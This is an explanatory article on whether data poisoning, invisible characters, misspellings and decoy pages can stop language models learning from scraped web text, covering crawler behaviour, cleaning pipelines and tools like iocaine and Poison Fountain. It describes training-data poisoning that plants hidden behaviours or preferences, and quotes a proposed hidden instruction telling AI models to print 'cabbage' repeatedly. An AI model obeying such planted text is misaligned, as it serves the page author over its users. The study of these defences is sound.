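# Can data poisoning or altered text stop language models from learning from scraped web pages?

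## How a web page reaches a language model

Some website owners use text perturbation and data poisoning against AI crawlers, the programs that automatically download web pages for AI companies. Perturbation alters a real text but leaves it readable to people, for example by misspelling words or inserting invisible characters. Poisoning means publishing false, broken or nonsensical content so that models trained on it become worse or behave differently. Both tactics appeal to owners because the usual way to turn a crawler away, a robots.txt file listing which programs may visit which pages, works only if the crawler's operator honours it.

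Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building one, the model makes these predictions over an enormous body of text and is corrected as it goes. It learns a great deal about language and the world this way. The model also answers questions by predicting words, since the most likely continuation of a question is usually its answer. A web page can therefore affect what a model writes either as part of its pre-training text or as part of the text it is given when someone asks it something.

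### Two routes, different crawlers

The large AI companies run separate programs for these two routes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather pages that may go into training, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. A third program, OAI-SearchBot, gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot.

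A robots.txt file can set different rules for different programs, but the companies do not promise that all their programs will follow them. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request, whereas Anthropic lets site owners block Claude-User as well. Since October 30, 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a general machine-readable signal meaning "no AI training".

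The separation is incomplete. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single download for both purposes, so the server may not get two visits that it could answer differently. Many training sets also start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web snapshots, which a developer can use without visiting the site.

### From download to training text

When a crawler visits a web page, such as an essay on a translator's website, it downloads the page's HTML. This code contains the essay along with menus, styling instructions and hidden elements. A program called an extractor then has to pull out the prose.

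The result depends surprisingly heavily on the extractor. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extractors over the same archive and then applied the same filters to the output. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. It is especially uncertain whether extraction removes text that a page's styling hides from human visitors. Extractors are supposed to discard this text, but Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ExpShield*, a proposal for protecting web text with invisible changes, point out that common parsing tools such as Beautiful Soup keep it.

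Developers then clean the pages. Commercial developers rarely describe how, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every step. Its pipeline started with 252.6 billion web documents and processed them roughly as follows.

1. A blocklist of addresses removes spam and adult sites.
2. Length rules remove documents that are very short or very long.
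3. Character rules remove documents with too many symbols or too few letters.
4. Repetition and spam rules remove documents that repeat themselves heavily or contain stock spam phrases.
5. A small language classifier keeps only documents in English.
6. A last set of rules works at the level of sentences, and 38.8 billion documents remain after it.
7. Exact deduplication removes identical copies, which leaves 12.8 billion.
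8. Fuzzy deduplication removes near-identical copies, which leaves 9.8 billion.
9. Substring deduplication cuts out long passages that recur across the collection, such as headers and footers, which leaves 9.7 billion.
10. Two more classifiers sort what is left into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, so that the developers can draw more heavily on the better tiers.

The final training mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. An original essay in good English has a better chance of being kept, since much of what was discarded was copies, spam or text in other languages. Pages in other languages can still end up in other training data. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, starts from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that an English filter rejects.

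Engineers designed these filters to remove junk, and experiments are needed to show how well they catch deliberately altered pages. When the Olmo 3 pipeline finds near-identical copies of a page, it keeps the most recent. If an owner lightly alters an essay that has been online for years, the new version could therefore replace the clean one. A heavily altered version might no longer count as a near-copy, though, and the clean version from an older snapshot would then stay in the pool.

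### Tokens and the invisible character

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair, so common words end up as one token and rare ones as several.

For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "language" is a single token, number 16129. Liu and colleagues inserted a zero-width space, an invisible character, after the fourth letter. The word looks the same on screen, but the tokeniser now splits it into four different tokens: 17204 ("lang"), 9525 (the invisible character), 84 ("u") and 496 ("age").

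Splitting a word into pieces doesn't necessarily stop a model from finding it, because models process words in pieces all the time. Jurafsky and Martin show the German title of an Einstein paper, whose twelve words become 27 tokens, yet models can still read German. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how the early and middle layers of the network combine the pieces and retrieve a representation of the whole word, as if from an inner lexicon.

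A model can fail to reassemble a word from its fragments. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into artificial fragments before feeding them to Llama 2-7B. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted almost the same next words as it did for the intact word. When they split it before the final "d", the model continued with "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word. The number of pieces alone is therefore a poor guide to whether reassembly will work, because the position of the split also matters.

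Re-cutting text into different tokens often does only modest damage to a model's performance on whole tasks. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the text re-cut at random. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. Models that had only been pre-trained, without the later training that turns them into assistants, were much worse at writing replies. Their replies were garbled, although they sometimes reflected the question. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that how well a model tolerates re-cutting also depends on the language.

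These experiments differ somewhat from the zero-width case because they split the same text into different tokens without adding anything, whereas the invisible character leaves a foreign token in the middle of the word. They still show that a changed token sequence does not prove that meaning was lost. Finding out whether it was requires testing the model on the altered text.

### Loss and perplexity

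Suppose the essay has survived cleaning and its tokens are in the training set. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program looks up the probability of the token that really comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. *Large Language Models*, a chapter in the January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, defines the loss of a text as the average over its positions:

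$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

Jurafsky and Martin's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next word is "all", and 2.53 if it is "that". If "all" is followed by "the", to which the model now gives a probability of 0.77, the loss on that second word is 0.26. The average loss over the two words is then 0.54 and the perplexity is 1.72, equivalent to choosing among somewhat fewer than two equally likely words. A model that gave four possible next words equal probability would have a perplexity of exactly 4.

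Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to lower this average. An essay full of zero-width spaces will have a high loss at first, because hardly any other text continues "lang" with an invisible character. This shows that the text is unusual, but not that a model can't learn from it. A better measure of whether the essay is protected is a model's loss on the *original* wording after training on the altered version, which Liu and colleagues try to keep high. Perplexities of the two versions are also hard to compare directly, because the formula averages over tokens and the altered version has more of them.

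### Reading at answer time

The second route is much shorter. When somebody asks a chatbot about the translator's essay, the system fetches the page and adds its text to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to predict its reply. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Most of the cleaning steps above don't apply, and the essay may be the only source in the context, whereas in training it was one of billions of documents.

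Some processing still happens before a page enters the model's context. Anthropic's web fetch tool, which lets developers give its Claude models access to web pages, does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser. Its documentation, *Web fetch tool*, puts an average page at about 2,500 tokens. A version from February 2026 also allows Claude to write code that filters the page first. Agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often have a model summarise the pages they fetch, because long pages use up the available context. Wang (2026), in *Out of Sight*, uses invisible characters to target this summarising step, and observes that poisoning a model's training data cannot interfere with this kind of reading.

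An altered page can affect an answer the same day if the model retrieves it live, but training data can be many months old when a model is released. Olmo 3, which appeared late in 2025, used web snapshots that ended in December 2024.

### What a site owner changes, and what "stopping" a model could mean

Unlike a decoy page, a perturbed page carries the real text into these routes. Liu and colleagues make this a formal condition of their method, under which the owner may add characters but must keep all the original ones. Their stated aim is only to keep one text from being memorised, not to improve or degrade the model. Misspelling is a looser form of perturbation because it replaces characters.

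Decoy pages, a form of poisoning, are machine-generated pages that a server gives to crawlers instead of the real site or alongside it. If decoys replace the essay, the crawler never gets it, and any nonsense would work equally well. If they are served alongside the essay, it remains as learnable as before, and the decoys can matter only through their effect on the model as a whole. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such effects that a poisoner might want: making the model produce particular claims or recommendations, and making it perform worse.

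An owner who talks about stopping a model from extracting meaning could therefore mean any of four outcomes, and each has to be measured separately.

**Understanding at reading time.** The experimenter asks a model questions about the original page and the altered page, then compares its answers. Wang measures how much information a summary loses and how accurately an agent performs later tasks that depend on that summary. No training takes place, so the result does not show what a model would learn from the same page.

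To test whether a model memorises one text, the experimenter trains it on the altered essay and checks whether it has retained the original wording, for instance by comparing its loss on the essay with that of a model that was not trained on it. A model that can't reproduce a sentence may still have learned every fact in it from other pages.

To measure how altered or nonsensical pages affect a model's general capability, researchers need to train two models by the same recipe, one with those pages in its training data and one without, and give both a broad set of tests. The Olmo 3 developers use 43 tasks, in areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. Small effects are hard to detect because scores vary by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated small training runs three times, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points, so a half-point drop in a single run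 could easily be due to chance.

Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then tested the models on 20 new pairs of sentences, where the two sentences in each pair were identical except that the rivals' names were swapped. They counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the sentence that favoured the poisoner's choice. A mathematics test would not detect a planted preference like this.

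## The case for altering and poisoning pages

The argument for spoiling web pages usually begins with the failure of methods that rely on AI companies' cooperation. Heydon Pickering, a web designer and writer, makes this argument in *Poisoning Well*, an essay on his own site. Authors who publish on the open web can't withhold their text from AI companies without also withholding it from readers. A robots.txt rule against GPTBot works only if OpenAI chooses to obey it, and new AI companies appear so often that authors would have to keep adding crawlers to the file indefinitely. But authors still control what a crawler finds on their pages and can spoil that text without anyone's permission.

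An author can act alone, but proponents don't expect that to achieve much. Pickering admits that his gesture will do little and wonders what would happen if lots of writers copied it. The developers of iocaine, a tool that feeds nonsense to crawlers, end their description of it with a call for wide adoption: "Lets make AI poisoning the norm."

Some proponents support these methods for the more practical reason that crawlers overload their servers. In February 2025, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, complained of scraper traffic heavy enough for its readers to notice. TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites, counted one AI bot visit for every 50 human visits in the second quarter of 2025 and one for every 31 in the fourth, Digiday reported. A site owner with this problem may be satisfied with diverting crawlers somewhere harmless, whether or not any model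 gets worse.

### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Crawlers that belong to large companies and collect training data mostly obey robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two websites, one with a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers and one with a file that disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded the rules and ignored them, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading them.

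Programs that fetch pages at a user's request did much worse. In November 2024 the researchers asked various chatbots and apps to open the two sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt, but many apps in ChatGPT's store rely on outside services to fetch pages. Of 23 such services, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one read it and reliably complied.

The companies have loosened their policies since that test. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI edited its documentation on December 9, 2025 to remove the promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. In March 2026, Google added a new program, Google-Agent, to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt. These changes matter to owners who want to keep a chatbot from reading a page when it answers a question, but they don't show that training crawlers have stopped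 obeying the file.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports that AI bots violated robots.txt in 13.26% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. PPC Land later reported a TollBit figure of 15% for AI page fetchers in Europe. These figures call for some caution because TollBit sells a remedy for the problem it measures. They are still compatible with the controlled test, because TollBit counts requests, while Liu, Luo and colleagues counted crawlers. A few busy crawlers that ignore robots.txt could make a large share of the requests even if most crawlers obey it.

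Some crawlers hide their names, so site owners can't single them out in robots.txt, which addresses crawlers by name. Dan Silvers built a website for a fictitious company, with a practically unlimited supply of pages, and let every bot in. His July 2026 talk, *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), reported a billion requests in five months. The largest share, 247.6 million, came from traffic that he attributes to Alibaba's Qwen. That traffic was disguised as visits from the Chrome browser on an Android phone, arriving through Google.

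Silvers also counted how often each bot fetched robots.txt. These counts are a poor test of whether the bots obey the file, because Silvers wanted them to visit and there was little for them to disobey. GPTBot made 150.7 million requests and fetched the file five times, whereas ClaudeBot made 63.1 million and fetched it 244,916 times. OpenAI's search crawler fetched the file 194,888 times, and GPTBot may have been relying on those copies.

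### Why proponents don't simply block

A server can block a crawler outright instead of asking it to stay away. Liu, Luo and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024. Blocking works well against a crawler that identifies itself, but badly when the same crawler collects pages for both search and AI training. Google and Apple each use a single crawler for both, so a site owner who blocks it may disappear from search results. The only way to refuse training alone is to add a special entry to robots.txt, which is again a request rather than a block.

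Proponents add that blocking makes some crawlers harder to deal with. Gergely Nagy, who wrote iocaine, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he used to answer crawlers with error pages, and some of them came back in disguise and in greater numbers. When he served them garbage with a code meaning "success", they behaved better. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) prefers decoys for much the same reason, saying that blocking alerts the crawler's operator that it has been detected. Both accounts come from people with long experience of bots, but neither includes figures.

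Many authors can't use either defence. Of the 203 artists whom Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers examined more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most were on hosting services that don't let customers edit the file.

The proponents are right that robots.txt is only a request and that disguised crawlers get past it. But Pickering exaggerates when he suggests that practically no AI crawler respects it. In the best test available, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic did, so an owner worried only about those two could start by adding a few lines to robots.txt.

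### Writing þ for "th"

The simplest way to alter text is to change its spelling. Some people on internet forums replace "th" with þ, the letter thorn from Old English and Icelandic, so that "the thing" becomes "þe þing". This requires no server or software, so it is open to people who only comment on other people's sites and have no robots.txt file to edit.

Replacing "th" with "þ" changes the tokens a model receives, since "the" is a single token and the rare "þe" is usually several. But the substitution is perfectly regular, and the rest of each word is unchanged.

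People who write þ in their comments may hope for either of two opposing effects. One is that a model will fail to understand or learn from the comment. The other is that a model will learn from it and begin writing þ in its own replies, which would be a planted change in its output. The practice spread as a personal habit, and the people who use it have offered no measurements of either effect.

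### A second, nonsensical copy of each article

Pickering publishes a corrupted copy of each of his articles beside the unaltered original. When he builds his site, a script replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and some stock expressions in the copies with random entries from a word list. "You can't stop these crawlers" becomes "You can't melt these crawlers". The script sometimes replaces part of a word by mistake. In one place it replaced the "raw" in "crawlers" with "lazy", producing "clazylers". Pickering decided that these errors were probably an advantage.

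Pickering also had to keep the corrupted copies away from search engines, because they could damage his ranking. Each real article links to its corrupted copy with a "nofollow" tag, which asks crawlers not to follow the link. The copies also carry an instruction not to index them, and robots.txt bars Google's crawler from that part of the site. He is relying on Google to respect these signals and on AI crawlers to ignore them, which he calls "a leap of faith". An AI crawler that respects nofollow will collect only the real article.

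Pickering wants to lower the quality of models in general. He hopes their output will contain "more obvious" gibberish and that AI companies will think twice about ignoring nofollow. He doesn't claim to protect the articles, and says crawlers can still read the originals. He hasn't measured the effect, isn't sure what kind of nonsense works best, and asks readers who know more to get in touch. At the very least, he writes, the copies will use up some of the crawlers' resources.

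### Nonsense generators and how a Markov chain works

Pickering's site has one corrupted page for every real one. Nepenthes and iocaine, both released in January 2025, generate new pages for as long as a crawler keeps requesting them. Tools like these have to produce text with very little computation, so they usually use a Markov chain, which picks each word based only on the previous word or few words.

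The program first reads some source text and counts which words follow which. In the simplest version, the probability of writing word $b$ after word $a$ is

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{times } b \text{ follows } a \text{ in the source}}{\text{times any word follows } a \text{ in the source}}$$

Suppose the whole source is "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the bird". The word "the" appears four times, followed once by "cat", twice by "dog" and once by "bird". So after "the", the program will write "dog" half of the time, and "cat" or "bird" a quarter of the time each. After "dog", it is equally likely to write "and" or "saw". Starting from "the" and drawing at random, it might produce "the cat saw the dog saw the dog and the bird". Every neighbouring pair of words occurs in the source, but the sentence as a whole is incoherent.

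A language model can stay on a subject because it draws on everything in its context. The chain loses the subject after a word or two, but it uses almost no computing power. Nagy's demonstration site mixes *1984*, *Brave New World*, Swift's *A Modest Proposal* and the script of *Bee Movie*, and has produced phrases such as "guard would suddenly appear from round the table".

**Nepenthes** puts this kind of text in pages that link only to more such pages, and sends each page very slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Its pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, described two uses in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. In the "defensive" use, fake addresses flood the site so that a crawler is unlikely to reach the real content. The "offensive" use is for owners with spare bandwidth who "just want to see these AI models burn". Aaron B cites a server log with millions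 of hits to counter an anonymous commenter's claim that such traps are easy to avoid. The log shows that crawlers entered the maze, but not whether this harmed any model.

The owner's settings determine which crawlers enter the trap. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), a blog post, describes an installation that trained the chain on Homer's *Iliad* and barred all crawlers in robots.txt, so only those that ignored the file would get the nonsense. This seems fair, but if GPTBot or ClaudeBot obeys the file, it never downloads the poison, and models trained on its downloads would be unaffected.

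**Iocaine** examines every request before the website answers. It sends a visitor into the maze if the visitor's name is on a public list of AI crawlers, whether or not that crawler would have obeyed robots.txt. It does the same to any visitor that identifies itself as Chrome or Firefox but doesn't send a piece of information that those browsers normally send. All other visitors get the real page.

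The maze also helps catch crawlers that these checks miss. Iocaine puts a distinctive string in the address of every fake page. Crawler operators often collect addresses with simple programs, then download the pages later with real browsers, which are harder to detect. If a browser requests an address containing the string, the address must have come from the maze, and iocaine sends the browser back there. Nagy says an error page would be much less useful because crawlers are less likely to follow its links.

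By his own figures, Nagy was serving about 30 million garbage pages a day, with a record of 70 million. During the podcast interview, his server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from bots in the maze, and iocaine was using about a quarter of one processor. Running the trap can still cause problems. When a wave of bots arrived at roughly 4,000 requests a second, the site went offline for a few hours. Nagy recovered by cutting off anything that requested a maze address instead of serving it garbage.

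### Wasting a crawler's time and damaging a model

The makers often discuss the two aims together. Iocaine's description now puts reducing server load first, and Nagy has reasonable evidence from his own machine that it works for that purpose. He also believes that the garbage ruins models. He told the podcast that some 200 malicious pages can make an entire model worthless, a finding he attributed to Anthropic, and he asked what 30 million would do. The experiment he seems to have in mind used 250 documents to plant one hidden behaviour, which is different from ruining the whole model.

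His 30 million is also a count of downloads, not of pages that a model trained on. A wasted download uses the crawler operator's resources even if the page never reaches a training set. To damage a model, the page must survive cleaning and then affect training. Silvers's billion requests are excellent evidence that crawlers will download fake pages in enormous quantities, but not that those pages survive cleaning or affect training.

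### Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched its own maze in March 2025. When it detects a bot that ignores instructions not to crawl, it adds links to the pages it serves that bot. The links are hidden from people and lead to decoy pages that an AI model wrote in advance, which are marked so that search engines won't index them. Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four links deep into such material, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot and uses the data to improve bot detection for all its customers.

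Judging by Cloudflare's own announcement, AI Labyrinth is fairly clearly not data poisoning, though news coverage often groups the two together. The company says it does not want to spread misinformation, and it describes the decoy text as "real and related to scientific facts", only irrelevant to the site being crawled. A model trained on that text would be learning from ordinary machine-written prose about science. Cloudflare also mentions confusing bots, but it describes a crawler spending its time on the wrong pages.

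AI Labyrinth therefore does not aim directly at any of the four outcomes. It could limit what a model learns from a site by keeping the crawler away from the real pages. Cloudflare claims that the decoys significantly reduce a crawler's ability to gather useful training data, but it gives no measurement of that reduction. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) left the tool out of its comparison of anti-bot defences because the tool is meant to waste bots' time and computing resources, not to block them. Cloudflare still offered the tool in August 2026 and gives the same purpose in its documentation, *AI Labyrinth*.

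### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is the project most openly intended to damage models. It came to public attention in January 2026, when Futurism described its aim as tricking crawlers into collecting training data that sabotages AI systems. Futurism also repeated a source's claim to The Register that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

A site owner who joins changes the server's settings so that requests from suspected crawlers go to a central service, which replies with newly generated text or code. The text resembles technical documentation and, unlike the output of a Markov chain, reads normally, but its content contains errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of valid code with two branches swapped, so that each case gets the treatment meant for the other. In another example, a fluent passage refers to a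 team that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 68.0% of the sample, with similar rates for code and text.

| Finding | Code (164 documents) | Text (158 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defect | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Broken logic | 56.7% | 62.7% |

In addition, 57.9% of the code documents misused a real programming interface, and 41.8% of the text documents stated a made-up fact. The service therefore mostly does what its developer says, although the checkers found nothing wrong with nearly a third of the sampled documents.

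These measurements describe the poisoned text, not its effect on a model trained on it. For evidence of harm, Poison Fountain cites the same 250-document experiment that Nagy appears to rely on, but the two are only loosely comparable. That experiment planted one particular behaviour, while Poison Fountain makes up new errors for each request, and 98% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique. Errors this varied don't push a model towards any single claim. They could only be expected to make it less reliable in general, which would need a separate test.

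The project's developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the owners. Other tools build on the project. Miasma, released in March 2026, forwards crawlers to the Poison Fountain service, and Slopinator packages the faulty code into software projects and uploads them to GitHub. Uploading to GitHub may matter more for code, because some training sets for programming models draw on GitHub and not on web pages.

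Data poisoning is a minority tactic even among people who are angry about AI. Zhang and colleagues looked for actions against AI in Reddit communities that support, oppose or debate it, and only 4.6% of the actions they found involved data poisoning. Far more involved tools that alter images, such as Glaze and Nightshade. In Poison Fountain's own Reddit community, where the developer had written more than half of the posts, 39.5% of the threads contained a claim that the method works and 16.3% contained some doubt about it.

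## The case against, and the view that being discarded is enough

Many of the arguments against altering and poisoning pages come from programmers on internet forums. In January 2026, atomic128's thread *Poison Fountain* on Hacker News drew several of these arguments within five hours, along with replies from the project's supporters. The critics mostly think AI companies can undo or filter out anything a site owner does.

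### Reading the page from a screenshot

Any words people can read on a page must appear on their screens, so a company can open the page in a browser, take a screenshot and extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR). One commenter in the thread applied this to a newspaper that sends poisoned articles to crawlers. The company would need one paid subscription and an automated copy of Chrome, and could find the poison by comparing the subscriber's version with the crawler's.

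A screenshot of a page leaves out invisible characters. It also defeats ShieldFont, which puts the wrong words in a page's code and uses a special font to display the right ones. Misspellings still appear in the screenshot, but a company can reverse them with search and replace if they follow a fixed rule, such as þ for "th". Critics expect models to understand irregular misspellings, as people do.

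Proponents reply that recovering the text costs money on every page. Liu and colleagues accept that OCR would remove the invisible changes made by their method, ExpShield, but consider it too expensive for large-scale crawling. This is less convincing now that OCR is cheap. Amazon Textract and Google Vision charged $1.50 per thousand pages in March 2026, according to *DharmaOCR* (2026). The *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) prices 2,000 scanned pages at 1 yuan, about 14 US cents. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes about 860,000 pages a day on one GPU.

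At those rates, the web documents that went into Olmo 3 would cost roughly this much to read, if each filled a single page:

| Method | 3.15 billion documents in the final mix | 252.6 billion documents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Textract or Google Vision | $4.7 million | $379 million |
| GLM-OCR | $220,000 | $18 million |
| OCRia-1 | 3,700 GPU-days | 294,000 GPU-days |

The real cost would be higher, because many web pages are long and a browser has to load each one first. Even so, a large company could afford OCR for the pages it most wants, and it could save most of the expense by using OCR only where a page's code looks odd. Invisible characters don't require OCR. Liu and colleagues object that a developer would have to check hundreds of billions of tokens to remove them. But a tokeniser already processes all that text, so deleting a known list of characters along the way adds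 little work.

People can read some text that machines can't. Dezeen's *Decoy Font lets humans hide their writing from AI* (2026) describes a font by Eric Lu that draws one letter in soft shading and a different one over it in thin, sharp outline. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images with this font and showed them to ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People read the shaded text correctly 96.3% of the time. No model got above 1%, even when told to ignore the outlines. But when the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels on each side, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text correctly 94% to 100% of the time. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that models also struggle with cut or overlapping text that people read easily.

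Anyone who thinks to shrink the image can defeat Decoy Font, which protects only pictures of text. On an ordinary web page, a crawler would take the plain words from the code, so the font would have no effect.

In *Legibility vs. Extractability*, Nguyen, Tran and Huynh tested a blur that clears only around the reader's cursor. It cut the accuracy of four chatbots reading screenshots to about 5%. Special fonts were much less effective, and three of the four chatbots read two of the three fonts almost perfectly. An automated browser can also move a cursor, so the blur would probably make copying slower and more expensive without preventing it.

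### Using a public tool to train a detector

A developer with access to a tool for altering text could run it on thousands of clean pages and train a classifier to tell the altered versions from the originals. The developer could also use these pairs to train a model that restores the original text. The classifier wouldn't have to be especially accurate, because a company with billions of pages can discard some clean ones by mistake and still have enough.

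Researchers have removed such protections from images. Glaze and Nightshade add faint changes to artwork to disrupt training, and people have downloaded them almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used public protection tools to make their own examples, then trained a network to isolate the added pattern so that they could subtract it. The network detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need matched examples. It used FLUX, a general-purpose image model, to clean 19 protected Van Gogh images, with better results than an earlier specialised attack.

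Being able to run a transformation doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn to reverse it. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Anyone can produce unlimited pairs of texts and hashes, yet nobody has trained a model on such pairs that recovers an arbitrary text from its hash. But hashing is no use for publishing an essay, because people can't read a hash either. An altered essay has to give readers enough clues to work out the words, and a model gets the same clues. A page of hashes would also be easy to recognise and discard.

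The counterexample is more useful to poisoners, because their decoys don't have to carry a message that anyone can recover. But the decoys still have to look enough like normal text to get past a detector.

Proponents can answer that an author may keep a tool private or keep changing it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the regularity of the patterns it removes, and explores less regular ones. Foerster's team also hopes its attack will lead to better protection. A script one author wrote for one site might go unnoticed for years. But many proponents want a method that thousands of people use. Such a method would be worth a company's time to study, and each public release would supply new examples.

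### Finding the same facts on other pages

Critics also argue that a model can do without any one site because other sites contain the same facts. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens when a developer leaves out every site that objects. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed all documents from sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original collection and another on the filtered one.

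The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with the objecting sites and 42.8 without them. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well brought it to 42.6. The scores changed little partly because other sites republish articles. Removing the *New York Times*'s own pages reduced the share of documents with a long passage in common with its articles only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

Medical knowledge was harder to replace. When Fan and colleagues put the missing medical pages back late in a longer training run, the model's score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on one set of biomedical questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of public health and science questions. They also wrote 1,000 questions about details in *New York Times* articles. The model trained with the objecting sites answered 28.9% correctly and the one trained without them 27.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

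Proponents can reply that some pages have no substitutes. If a translator explains in an essay why they chose a particular word, that explanation may not exist anywhere else. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their method to text that other sites haven't widely copied. The reply works for original writing, but it is little help to anyone who wants to keep a model from learning about a well-known subject.

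### Giving AI companies free examples of poison

One commenter in the Hacker News thread imagined AI companies thanking Poison Fountain for its "free work" and using its output to improve their filters. Another replied, "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve," meaning that a filter strict enough to catch every poisoned page would also throw out a lot of good ones.

The starving rat argument is a good reply if poison closely resembles normal text. A supporter posted a sample of the project's code that gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and challenged readers to find the errors at a glance. A simple test for gibberish would miss this. But a comment in the same code used a radius of 6,470 kilometres, and a capable model asked to check the file could detect the contradiction. Poison Fountain produces new text for each request, so a company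 can't simply block known copies, but it can collect as many labelled examples as it likes.

Even critics in the thread conceded that poisoning could make data cleaning more expensive. A filter that removed every one of a site's decoys still wouldn't recover the articles they had replaced.

### The cost to human readers

Altered text can be a serious problem for people who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. Most screen readers work from the page's code, just as crawlers do. W3C's *Technique F71*, part of the web standards body's accessibility guidance, counts look-alike letters as a failure unless the page also supplies the normal text. Its example looks like "cook" but mixes Greek, Cyrillic and Latin letters, so text-to-speech software can't read it as the intended word.

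W3C's *Technique F32* treats white space inside words as a failure too. A screen reader may read "W e l c o m e" one letter at a time, and a space in the Japanese name for Tokyo makes it say "Higashi Kyo". In PowerMapper's *Space separated words Screen reader compatibility* (2025), the word "S A L E" caused problems in 98 combinations of screen reader and browser. These examples use ordinary spaces, and zero-width spaces may behave differently.

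Misspellings probably also make reading harder for people who read English as a second language. They may find it harder to guess a word from context, and a dictionary won't list the misspelt form. At least one regular user of þ has said that the complaint about screen readers is the one that makes them consider stopping.

Some proponents are looking for methods that don't disrupt human readers. Bailey, in *consent llm scrapers and poisoning the well*, wants protection that leaves screen readers, reader mode and RSS feeds working. He proposes ending each post with text, hidden from view and from assistive technology, that tells AI models to print "cabbage" one hundred thousand times. ShieldFont has a trial feature that gives screen readers the real text.

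A crawler can use whatever a screen reader uses, so if a page's code marks a passage to skip or supplies a correct version, the crawler can skip the same passage or take the same correct version. Decoy pages avoid this problem as long as the server doesn't mistake a person for a bot.

### Why being discarded can be a success

Both poisoners and their critics consider an alteration a failure if a filter removes the page. Liu and colleagues disagree, writing that if heavy alteration makes a text look so poor that a developer discards it, "there would be no violation" of the author's wishes.

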